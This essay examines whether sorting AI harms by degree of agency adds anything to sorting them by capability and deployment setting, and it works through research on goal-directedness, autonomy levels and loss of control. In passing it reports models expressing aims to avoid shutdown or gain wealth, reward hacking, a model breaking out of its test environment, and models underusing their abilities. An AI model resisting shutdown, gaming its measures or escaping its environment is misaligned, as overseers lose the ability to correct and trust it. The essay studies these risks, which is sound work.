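# Does Classifying AI Harms by Degree of Agency Add Anything to Classifying Them by Capability?

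## What is an agency-based account of harm, and what is it compared with?

Researchers need a way to sort the harms of artificial intelligence, if only to decide which systems to examine first and what to look for. An agency-based account sorts them by how far a system acts as an agent. Agency here means the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps, without being told how and without a human intervening between its decisions and their effects. Calling a system agentic in this sense does not imply that it is conscious or morally responsible. Defenders of the account expect harm to grow as systems become more agentic. Critics reply that agency is redundant, because someone who already knows what a system can do and where it is used learns nothing more from knowing how agentic it is.

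A shop could use a language model to handle refund requests in two ways. In the first, the model reads the complaint, drafts a reply and proposes an amount, and a clerk approves or rejects the draft. In the second, the shop connects the same model to its payment system and lets it issue refunds by itself. The model's capability, meaning what it can do when it is set up well and tries, is the same in both arrangements, but it has more agency in the second. If the model misreads a receipt in the first arrangement, the clerk may catch the mistake. In the second, the money leaves the account, and the model can repeat the mistake on every similar complaint until someone checks the books.

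### The four characteristics

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the agency-based account of harm. The paper, written for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without its operators or designers spelling out how. A shop that tells its model only to settle complaints fairly leaves much more unspecified than one that writes a rule for every kind of complaint. Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness, as Chan and colleagues define it, is the degree to which a system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable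 objective, such as a low count of open complaints. A narrower definition, which is easier to test, is the extent to which a system uses its capabilities towards a given goal. For example, a model may be able to check a customer's order history and still not do so. Long-term planning, the last of the four, covers decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions about the distant future. A model plans in this sense when it offers a small credit, waits to see whether the customer writes again, and holds the full refund in reserve.

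When the shop removes the clerk, only directness of impact has to change. The instructions, the objective and the length of the model's plans can stay the same. The refund case therefore isolates directness of impact, but a finding about removing a human approver would not automatically apply to vaguer instructions or longer plans.

Chan and colleagues give a fuller example, writing a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, clicks through the results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would search the internet for related work without further intervention, as WebGPT, an early language model with web access, could already do to some extent. The user would no longer need to specify which papers were relevant, but would also no longer be able to, so the same change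 would save effort and reduce the user's control.

The paper draws no line between agents and non-agents, on the grounds that philosophy, psychology, sociology and computer science all define agency differently and a yes-or-no definition would invite confusion. Instead, it treats a system as more agentic the more of the four characteristics it has. This avoids a fruitless argument over definitions, but the paper offers no scale for any of the four and no weights for combining them. It therefore gives no way to rank a system that acts directly but plans only a short way ahead against one that plans far ahead and reports to a human.

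Later writers have not settled how to define agency. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works on governing agentic AI, and they quote Singapore's January 2026 governance framework on the lack of consensus about what defines an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, also treat agency as a matter of degree, but with five dimensions instead of four: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time). Learning has no counterpart among the original four characteristics.

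Autonomy is a narrower idea than agency, though everyday usage treats them as the same. Autonomy is the extent to which people have set a system to run without its user's involvement. Chan and colleagues match it most closely to directness of impact and give the example of factory robots, many of which run for long periods without an operator. They count these robots as autonomous but not as agents, because the robots work within the factory and affect only the product they are making. A similar system in the shop could be a fixed script that refunds every order the courier marks as lost. The script runs unattended, but its designers have specified each step.

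Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that designers fully control an algorithm's behaviour, which they think is misleading for systems that learn from data. They borrow from principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who has different incentives and information. The principal does not tell the agent how to do the work. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principals and algorithmic systems as the agents.

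Talk of AI agents could let companies avoid responsibility for harm. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build these systems and the workers whose labour goes into them. Chan and colleagues share the concern but think we should still recognise machine agency, because people who rule it out in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own. They hold that humans remain responsible throughout, so the shop is responsible for a wrong refund whether or not a clerk saw it. They compare the case to negligent hiring, where the law can hold an employer liable for harm that an employee causes.

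### An argument for anticipation

The paper argues that researchers should anticipate harms from increasingly agentic systems before those harms arrive. Much of it defends the forecast that such systems will be developed and deployed. More agentic systems need less human labour, which makes them profitable. Militaries fear falling behind rivals, researchers and companies want the prestige, and regulation did little to prevent development or deployment in 2023. The paper adds that agency may emerge from general improvements in capability even when nobody tries to build it.

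That forecast has held up well. The paper's examples of agents for the general public were early products such as AutoGPT, which chained calls to the language model GPT-4 to carry out a high-level task on a user's computer. Raji and Bashir cite surveys by the consultancy KPMG in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. But correctly forecasting that agents would spread is not evidence that their agency makes them harmful, and the paper offers much less on that question.

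Chan and colleagues describe several classes of expected harm, from delayed effects on society to the concentration of power, and support them with reasoning and examples from existing algorithms. They do not measure the agency of a set of systems and compare it with the harm those systems caused. They acknowledge this when they call for metrics of agency, so that researchers can study when it "causes or is correlated with observed negative impacts."

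The paper's closest thing to a test concerns language models that developers trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching a goal. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that more of this training can make a model more likely to express aims such as gaining wealth or avoiding being switched off. Chan and colleagues think the training plausibly raises agency, so they treat the result as some evidence that agency is linked to such aims. They also warn against overstating it, since a model that expresses a desire has not yet acted on it. Another of their examples could support either classification. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success, can increase abruptly with the size of a model or the length of its training. Chan and colleagues explain that a more capable model is better at finding the flaws,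 which a critic could take as support for classifying harms by capability.

### Rival ways of sorting harm

Sorting by dangerous capability means judging a model by the worst it could do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine capabilities for developers to test, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to break out of the computing environment where a developer runs the model. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (it applies its capabilities harmfully without anyone intending it). Developers' safety frameworks work similarly when they set a capability threshold,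 a stated level of a dangerous capability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The refund model would get the same rating with or without the clerk. This approach overlaps with sorting by agency, though, because long-horizon planning is one of the nine capabilities.

Another tradition classifies harms by how they came about, as misuse or accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted that analysts had described both well but objected that some risks fit neither, such as the destabilising effect AI might have on nuclear deterrence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence for policymakers, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control over AI systems) and systemic risks (including effects on the labour market). In the shop, a fraudster talking the model into paying is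 misuse and a misread receipt is an accident, whether or not the clerk is present. Chan and colleagues resist the accident label for much of what concerns them. They distinguish agency from mistakes or bugs because a system may do harm by pursuing its objective effectively.

Others classify harms by deployment setting, meaning the tools and permissions a system has, the human oversight around it and the domain in which people use it. Much regulation relies on domain. Shevlane and colleagues point to the list of "high-risk" applications in the draft of the EU's AI Act, and object that a model with dangerous enough capabilities could pose risks even in a domain that seems safe. Chan and colleagues similarly object that rules tied to particular uses or sectors do not cover the development of agentic systems that could come to underlie many sectors at once. In the refund case, domain alone puts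 both arrangements in the same class, because both are retail refunds. Permissions and oversight do separate them, so deployment setting, when defined to include these, is the most serious rival to an agency-based account in this example.

### Propensity and affordances

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses "capability" as shorthand for what a system can do and "propensity" for what it tends to do. The refund model may be able to recognise a false claim and still tend to give in when a customer is angry. More capability never hurts performance on a task, but a propensity that is too strong or too weak can.

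Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned this difference into a formal model. They begin with a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

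P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A scales the result so that the peak is 1. Success is likely only when θ is between the two limits. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system chooses the $500 and an over-cautious one chooses the $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. If b₂ goes to infinity, the second curve drops out, leaving the ordinary formula for capability.

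Affordances are the tools, permissions and access that a deployment gives a system. The refund model's crucial affordance is its connection to the payment system, which the shop can add or remove without changing the model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of systemic risk, and components of agency appear under all three. The Code lists long-horizon planning and autonomous operation as capabilities, "goal-pursuing" as a propensity, and access to tools and the level of human oversight as affordances. Its affordances category is broad enough to cover much of the deployment setting.

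### The three tests

An agency-based account can earn its place in more than one way, and success in one would not guarantee success in the others.

Incremental prediction is how much a forecast of harm improves when another measure is added to one the forecaster already has. Suppose someone forecasts the harm done by many AI systems from capability alone, then from capability and agency together. If the second forecast is no more accurate, agency adds nothing to prediction, even if agency and harm are closely correlated. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made this kind of comparison for propensity. They used prompts to push six families of language models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge, and found that propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did separately. They predicted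 success on test questions rather than harm, and the measure they added was propensity, not agency, so their result illustrates the test without showing whether agency would pass it. If agency tends to emerge as capability improves, as Chan and colleagues suggest, the two will rise together across systems and their effects will be hard to separate. The cleanest comparison keeps the model the same and varies its agency, as in the shop example. Even then, a strict critic will want both forecasts to take the deployment setting into account.

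An agency-based account adds coverage if it picks out harms that misuse, accident and capability categories miss. This test can easily be set too low or too high. A critic can fit almost any unintended harm under "malfunction" by defining the word broadly enough, so a fairer standard is whether an analyst working through the existing categories would have thought to look for the harm.

The remaining test is whether knowing how agentic a system is would lead anyone to choose different safeguards. Chan and colleagues think it would, and raise the possibility of limiting agency for systems in certain sectors. The shop's manager has more ordinary options, and might cap the size of automatic refunds, keep a log that someone reads every evening, or bring back the clerk for unusual cases. If a manager who considered only permissions and oversight would have chosen the same measures, the concept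 of agency has made no difference to the shop's safeguards, even if it predicts losses well.

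## Is agency just another capability or deployment setting?

On the reductive view, existing classifications already cover every part of agency. A model's ability to plan is a capability, and whether a human stands between the model's decisions and their effects is a fact about its deployment. A thorough account of capabilities and deployment would include both, so a separate category for agency would add nothing. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, uses similar language, describing advanced AI as services with a growing set of capabilities, one of which is optional agency.

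People who hold this view can accept that agentic systems do more damage. If the shop's refund model loses more money once the clerk has gone, they will say that the clerk's absence explains the loss. They can think agency matters a great deal and still see no need to measure it separately, because it follows from capability and deployment setting, just as a field's area follows from its length and width.

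### Sorting the four characteristics

How far ahead a system plans depends on what its designers trained it to achieve as well as on what it can do, although Shevlane and colleagues listed long-term planning as a capability. Chan and colleagues cite research on simple predictive algorithms that, under some training procedures, have an incentive to shift users' interests instead of improving their predictions. Similarly, two video recommenders might be equally good at forecasting what a user will watch next month, but if only one has an objective that rewards next month's viewing, only that one has an incentive to plan ahead.

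Directness of impact fits under deployment setting better than any of the others fits under its heading. The analyst still has to check how oversight works in practice, because a clerk who approves everything hardly intervenes. Directness can also depend partly on the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) points out that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions has to judge which actions are consequential. If the refund model rarely classes a payment as consequential, it will rarely send one to the clerk for approval.

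Goal-directedness, in the narrower sense that can be written as a formula, is a propensity. Two systems with identical capabilities can differ in how goal-directed they are, as when one refund model checks order histories and another rarely does. The tendency to check also isn't a deployment setting, such as a tool, a permission or an approval step.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but a classifier whose designers count one class twice as heavily does. A language model that has learned only to match human text is not goal-directed in this sense, though developers usually make it so with further training on instructions and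 human feedback. Even without that training, a programmer can get goal-directed behaviour from the model by writing the goal into the prompt before every action. The goal then comes from the deployment, so the reductive view accounts for part of goal-directedness, but not the part that training builds into the model.

Underspecification is the hardest characteristic of agency to classify as either a capability or a deployment setting. Chan and colleagues define it by what a system can accomplish without a concrete specification, which makes it sound like an ability, but in any real case it also depends on the instruction. A shop can give the same model a vague instruction one day and an exact one the next, with the same tools and the same clerk. Lists of deployment settings such as permissions, oversight and domain don't normally include the wording of the task, although a critic could add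 it.

The system also has to fill in whatever the instruction leaves out. Chan and colleagues note that a more agentic system has a larger space of solutions to search. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which looked confusing when the program played it in its winning match against the champion Lee Sedol. The larger space also contains solutions that the operator would have forbidden had they thought of them. A model told to settle complaints fairly might pay every customer who writes in. Which solution a system tends to choose is another propensity.

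Capability and deployment setting, as people usually define them, therefore leave out propensities and the wording of the task. A critic can add both to the list and still claim that agency reduces to the items on it, but the longer list then contains most of what Chan and colleagues asked people to look at.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. In their example, an agent built on a frontier model can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer through its graphical interface. A user asks it to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The user's role varies, while the model, tools, computer and request stay the same.

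| Level | User's role | How the work gets done | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summaries and code | Direct every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
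| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a login screen or needs a sign-off | Supply passwords; approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and finds ways around obstacles | Read the activity log; press an emergency off-switch |

At level 1, the agent may be able to plan the research but leaves the planning to the user. It would score the same on a benchmark of planning ability at level 1 as at level 5, so autonomy cannot be just a capability.

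The example is weaker evidence against the reductive view than it first appears. Feng and colleagues describe five possible designs but do not build and compare them. They also hold the "operational environment" constant, but this covers only the computer and its software, not the user's power to edit, approve or take over. If the deployment setting includes human oversight, every step down the table changes that setting, so a critic can accept the whole table and keep the reductive view. Autonomy also depends partly on the agent's tools. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify an agent's level, and they would require a new assessment after a change of tools, since an agent that gains the power to alter a database has new occasions to ask for approval.

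The levels do not rank agents by risk either. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test in which a level 5 agent earns money on its own and a level 4 agent fails to. The test would rate the level 4 agent as safer. But if that agent failed only because it needed one click from its user, the two would carry similar risks in practice.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency. In their example, an agent that processes large numbers of calculations in the background, unsupervised and with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy but low agency. Another agent, which has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy. Chan and colleagues similarly count factory robots as autonomous but not agentic. The calculator agent has low agency because it has only one tool, and the robots lack agency because they affect only the product they are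 making. Both explanations depend on what the system is in a position to affect, so neither example shows that agency is something beyond capability and setting.

### Three conditions for losing control

Bengio and colleagues make a stronger claim for agency. They break it down into three conditions, each a matter of degree: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances and goal-directedness. They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the danger that concerns them most, which is humans irreversibly losing control of it. If so, removing any one would prevent most forms of that danger.

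A system with goals and wide access but little intelligence cannot outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate intelligence without affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome, who may think clearly but be unable to act on the world. They warn that affordances are hard to remove completely, since a model in a sealed computer can still influence the world through the people who talk to it. They worry about self-preservation because it helps with almost any goal. A system with intelligence and access but no goals therefore has no reason to resist being switched off.

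If they are right, capability alone is a poor guide to this kind of harm, because a system could know a great deal and still not be dangerous in this way. They propose to build such a system, which they call Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer Y to a question X is correct. In simplified notation, with D for the data and T for a theory:

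P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−length of T in bits)

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories

The first line gives more weight to theories that fit the data and are short to write down. The second averages the theories' predictions according to those weights. Suppose two equally short theories fit the data equally well, but one puts the chance of a new drug harming patients at 2% and the other at 40%. The system should answer 21%, whereas ordinary training can leave a neural network confidently relying on one of the theories.

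This design is meant to leave no room for goals. Each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for the sake of its effects. Training uses a fixed dataset and gives no reward for anything that happens in the world. The system keeps no memory of its interactions from one question to the next, and it can only output probabilities. Under their theory, Bengio and colleagues needed to remove only one condition, but they eliminate goal-directedness and also restrict affordances because agency comes in degrees and they want a margin of safety.

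The proposal is still mostly a research plan. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have tried the inference methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to generate. Their claim about the three conditions rests on argument, not on a comparison of systems with and without each condition, and it applies to loss of control, not to misuse. They acknowledge that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a bioweapon. The user would provide the goal and carry out the plan, so an evaluator would be right to worry about the system's knowledge even though the system is not an agent.

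A critic can easily classify intelligence as a capability and affordances as part of the deployment setting. That leaves the third condition, goal-directedness. If it always accompanied intelligence, the view that agency reduces to capability and deployment setting would still be nearly right in practice.

### Can a capable system remain a tool?

People were arguing about this well before language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, his main example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but has no quantity that it seeks to maximise. It scores the possible routes and displays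 the best one, and the user decides whether to take it.

*Tools versus agents*, a post discussing Karnofsky's critique, sets out his distinction as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out A. In the post's example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering produces two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. A person who reads the list can reject the first. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and expected the same to be true of very advanced AI.

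In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern accepts that tool AIs are possible but argues that agents will displace them. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only one of its steps gets faster. If human supervision takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, then improving the trading algorithm can't make the whole process more than twice as fast. The better the algorithm gets, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor. Gwern also doubts that supervision is worth as much as it seems, because people who rely on a tool lose the skill to check it. By his account, humans choosing among chess programs' suggestions once improved the results, but from about 2007 their own mistakes increasingly decided games.

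Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Acting also helps it to learn. A medical trial that can stop early may reach an answer with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs, and a system that picks its own training examples can learn more from fewer of them. Gwern extends this to choices inside a neural network, such as which part of an image to spend computation on. This stretches the word "agency" too far. A network that concentrates on one corner of a photograph is making a choice, but it isn't pursuing a goal in the world or bypassing a human, so Chan and colleagues would have no reason to call it more agentic.

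*Tools want to become agents* describes a simpler way for a tool to become an agent. Suppose an owner asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most powerful one the owner has, so the best plan may well be to let it act. The owner still has to agree, and the economic argument bears on whether they will.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, defended something close to Karnofsky's position. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a wide range of services that perform tasks for people, with agents as one kind of product among others. He gave the example of language translation, which could become superhuman and remain safe. A translator may draw on broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. He also argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions,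 as opposed to the work of carrying them out. However, he listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study, and warned that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

Chan and colleagues are more worried about such emergence, which they call "emergent agency". One of their examples is that language models can imitate the people who wrote their training text, as when a user had GPT-3 write a conversation between himself and Albert Einstein. Another is that adding "let's think step-by-step" to a prompt greatly improved models' multi-step reasoning, which is useful for long tasks. The prompting example shows an emergent ability to plan, which a critic would call a capability. The imitation example is better evidence of a propensity. Bengio and colleagues develop it further, arguing that a model trained on human text learns to imitate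 people who have goals, including self-preservation, and that nobody can anticipate every context that might bring out such a character.

Bengio and colleagues also explain how agency might emerge in a system that only answers questions. A system trained for long-run accuracy could do better by making the world more predictable. Its predictions could also change what they predict, as when an election forecast influences the vote. If any of several forecasts would come true once published, the system in effect chooses the outcome when it picks one. They therefore suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. They concede that a user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result.

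Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that capability brings goal-directedness. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a test in which OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* defends the general claim, using "wanting" to mean that a system acts as though it wanted something. In the discussion of that post, one contributor objects that he can come up with a plan for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply is that the question was whether anyone could do so without wanting anything at all. This is a fair answer, but it partly concedes the objection. If every good planner wants something and planners differ in what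 they want, then a capability score may show that a system has goals without showing which ones.

Gwern has turned out to be largely right about the spread of agents. Developers sell them because customers want them, as the book's supplement also notes. But his prediction that tools would be less intelligent fits language models less well. Chan and colleagues observe that these models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, and that programmers then connected them to other software so that they could carry out tasks in many steps. The same model can serve as a tool or an agent, much as Karnofsky supposed. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought that his general picture fitted the new technology "quite well", although he had not foreseen the technology itself. In 2025, Feng and colleagues could still cite Microsoft Copilot as a level 1 product, with the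 user in charge. Competition makes agency more common among capable systems, but developers can still choose whether to deploy a capable model as an agent.

### When the factors multiply

Chan and colleagues say that their characteristics increase agency "particularly in combination". If the same is true of risk, adding up separate scores for capability, affordances and goal-directedness can give the wrong answer. In this example, with invented scores between 0 and 1, two systems have the same affordances:

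| | Capability | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.045 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.09 |

System A is more capable and has the higher total if the scores are added, but B is twice as risky if they are multiplied. With multiplication, an extra 0.1 of capability adds 0.005 to A's product and 0.015 to B's, so the same improvement adds three times as much risk in the more goal-directed system. Someone who knew only the capability scores would then rank the two systems wrongly and misjudge which upgrade to worry about.

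Bengio and colleagues' three conditions imply something like a product, because if any one of them is zero, the result is zero. But neither they nor Chan and colleagues measure the relationship, and the phrase about combination concerns agency, not harm. A simple product is wrong for some harms. In misuse, a human supplies the goal, so a system with no goals of its own can still contribute to a disaster. Goal-directedness can also reduce harm. For example, a refund model that fully uses its ability to check order histories will pay out less money by mistake than one that uses it only partly. The product makes most sense for harm that a system causes by pursuing the wrong goal.

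Anyone with all three scores can multiply them, so the argument from combination does not show that agency is an additional factor. The argument does count against ranking systems by capability alone, and against assessing a model's capabilities and permissions separately without ever combining the results.

### How much of this is a dispute about words?

The critic could instead define "capability" broadly enough to include propensities. People already tend to use the word this way, and some developers' safety frameworks treat autonomy as one more dangerous capability. Goal-directedness would then be a capability by definition, and the reduction would succeed.

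Some of the disagreement is verbal. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, complains that people use "goal" both for the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self and an urge to survive, and for the narrow, context-dependent targets of software. He thinks no current AI system has goals of the evolved kind. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, similarly suggests that our intuitions about intelligence come from knowing only the evolved kind. The other side often means something weaker. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the pair as granting that AI has no desires of its own while reasoning about it as though it did. For goal-directedness, Chan and colleagues likewise require only that a system act as if its designers had built it to achieve an objective. Someone could therefore agree with both Boudry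 about drives and Chan and colleagues about goal-directedness.

But evaluators have to test abilities and tendencies differently, even if they call both "capabilities." To find out whether the refund model can detect a forged receipt, a tester should give it the best possible instructions and many attempts; a few clear successes are enough to show that it can. To find out how often it does so in normal use, the tester should keep the shop's ordinary setup and count how many forgeries get through.

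The remaining factual question is whether models with equal abilities are always equally goal-directed. If they are, the critic can use "capability" in the wider sense without losing any information. But if two models are equally able to spot a forgery and one of them usually doesn't check, the shop will lose more money with that one, and a test of their best performance won't show which one it is.

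## Can agency be measured separately from capability?

The first test, incremental prediction, requires a measure of agency that isn't just another measure of capability. Suppose a researcher rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, and adds this rating to a forecast of harm based on general test scores. Finishing long tasks takes skill, so the rating will mostly rise with the test scores and add little to the forecast. If it does improve the forecast, that may be because the general tests measured capability poorly, so the researcher can't learn anything about agency from either result.

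A useful measure of agency must be able to give different results for two systems with the same capability. Some researchers try to measure agency from a model's behaviour, by comparing what it does with what it could do. Others look at the software around the model and record what the developers allow the model to do.

### Performance as a share of ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its ability a model puts to use. They object that earlier work on AI often treated goal-directedness as the same thing as success at a task, which mostly reflects capability. Their own definition is a ratio:

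Goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of capability − random return)

The return is the average task score over many attempts, and the random return is the average score from choosing actions at random. A model that uses its full abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

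In an invented example, two models have to build the tallest tower they can. Stacking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm, and both models build one of 16.5 cm. Model A could have reached 17.5 cm by using its abilities fully, so its goal-directedness score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. Model B could not have built a taller tower, so its score is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1. Although A is more capable and B is more goal-directed, they would tie on a leaderboard of tower heights.

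### The block-stacking experiments

Researchers can observe the tower a model builds, but they have to estimate the one it would have built at full effort. Everitt and colleagues do this using smaller tasks, each of which tests one ability needed to build the tower.

In the simplest of the four main tasks, the model has three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging *n* readings divides the typical error by √*n*. A model would put blocks of 9.5 cm and 10 cm in the wrong order about 36% of the time if it measured each once, and about 7% of the time if it averaged sixteen readings of each.

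To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers record its errors on a separate task, estimating the height of a single block. They then simulate a model that measures equally well during the tower task. In each run, they add errors sampled from the model's own record to the true heights, pick the two blocks that then seem tallest, and calculate those blocks' real combined height. The average over 10,000 runs is the return at full use of capability. Picking two blocks at random gives the random return.

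The other tasks use the same method but involve more abilities. In one, the model is given the block heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. The researchers separately test how many arrangements it can generate, how accurately it calculates the resulting tower heights and whether it picks the best arrangement. In another task, the model must also build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia excerpt appears as a distraction. The last task combines all of this with noisy measurement.

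Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They repeated each task 30 times for each number of blocks. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept generating the environment's replies themselves.

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two measuring tasks, but the margin was too small to be sure. Every model took significantly fewer readings of each block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then, without doing so, built towers that were not the best available.

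Goal-directedness also differed from performance in these results. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes when they only had to build, but still scored very highly on goal-directedness because they built as well in the full task as they did in isolation.

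The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could either give up or start again. If the scores had reflected quirks of individual tasks, the order should have changed more. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from eight models in one toy environment, and the comparison with capability relies on the absence of a clear trend in the charts. The two highest-scoring models were also the two newest, so goal-directedness may be rising along with capability from one generation to the next.

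Conversation length alone does not explain the shortfall. When the researchers took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which struggled with long conversations.

The wording of the prompt explains part of the gap between a model's estimated potential and its performance. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the two-block tower when the researchers told it to "really go for it," and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. This supports the critic who counts the prompt as part of the deployment setting. But even with encouragement, the model performed well below its estimated potential, and different models given the same kind of prompt used different shares of their abilities.

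### Directed towards which goal?

The ratio depends on an accurate estimate of what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model is less likely to slack on a short task than on a long one. If it also slacks on the short tasks, they will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The ratio is also unstable for weak models. If a model could build a tower of at most 15.2 cm, and acting at random would produce one of 15 cm, an error of 0.1 cm in measuring the model's average tower would shift its score by 0.5.

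A deeper difficulty is deciding what the goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal and the agent. Someone trying to win a tennis match may behave just like someone trying to win it quickly, until the two aims call for different play. Likewise, a model whose goal is to build the tallest tower of blocks it can in a few steps will look weakly goal-directed to a researcher who scores only height.

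Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues its goals weakly, or that it is strongly pursuing another goal the researchers did not specify. The difference matters for forecasting harm. A refund model that skips checks because it weakly pursues its assigned goal needs a different remedy from one that skips them because its training rewarded closing complaints quickly.

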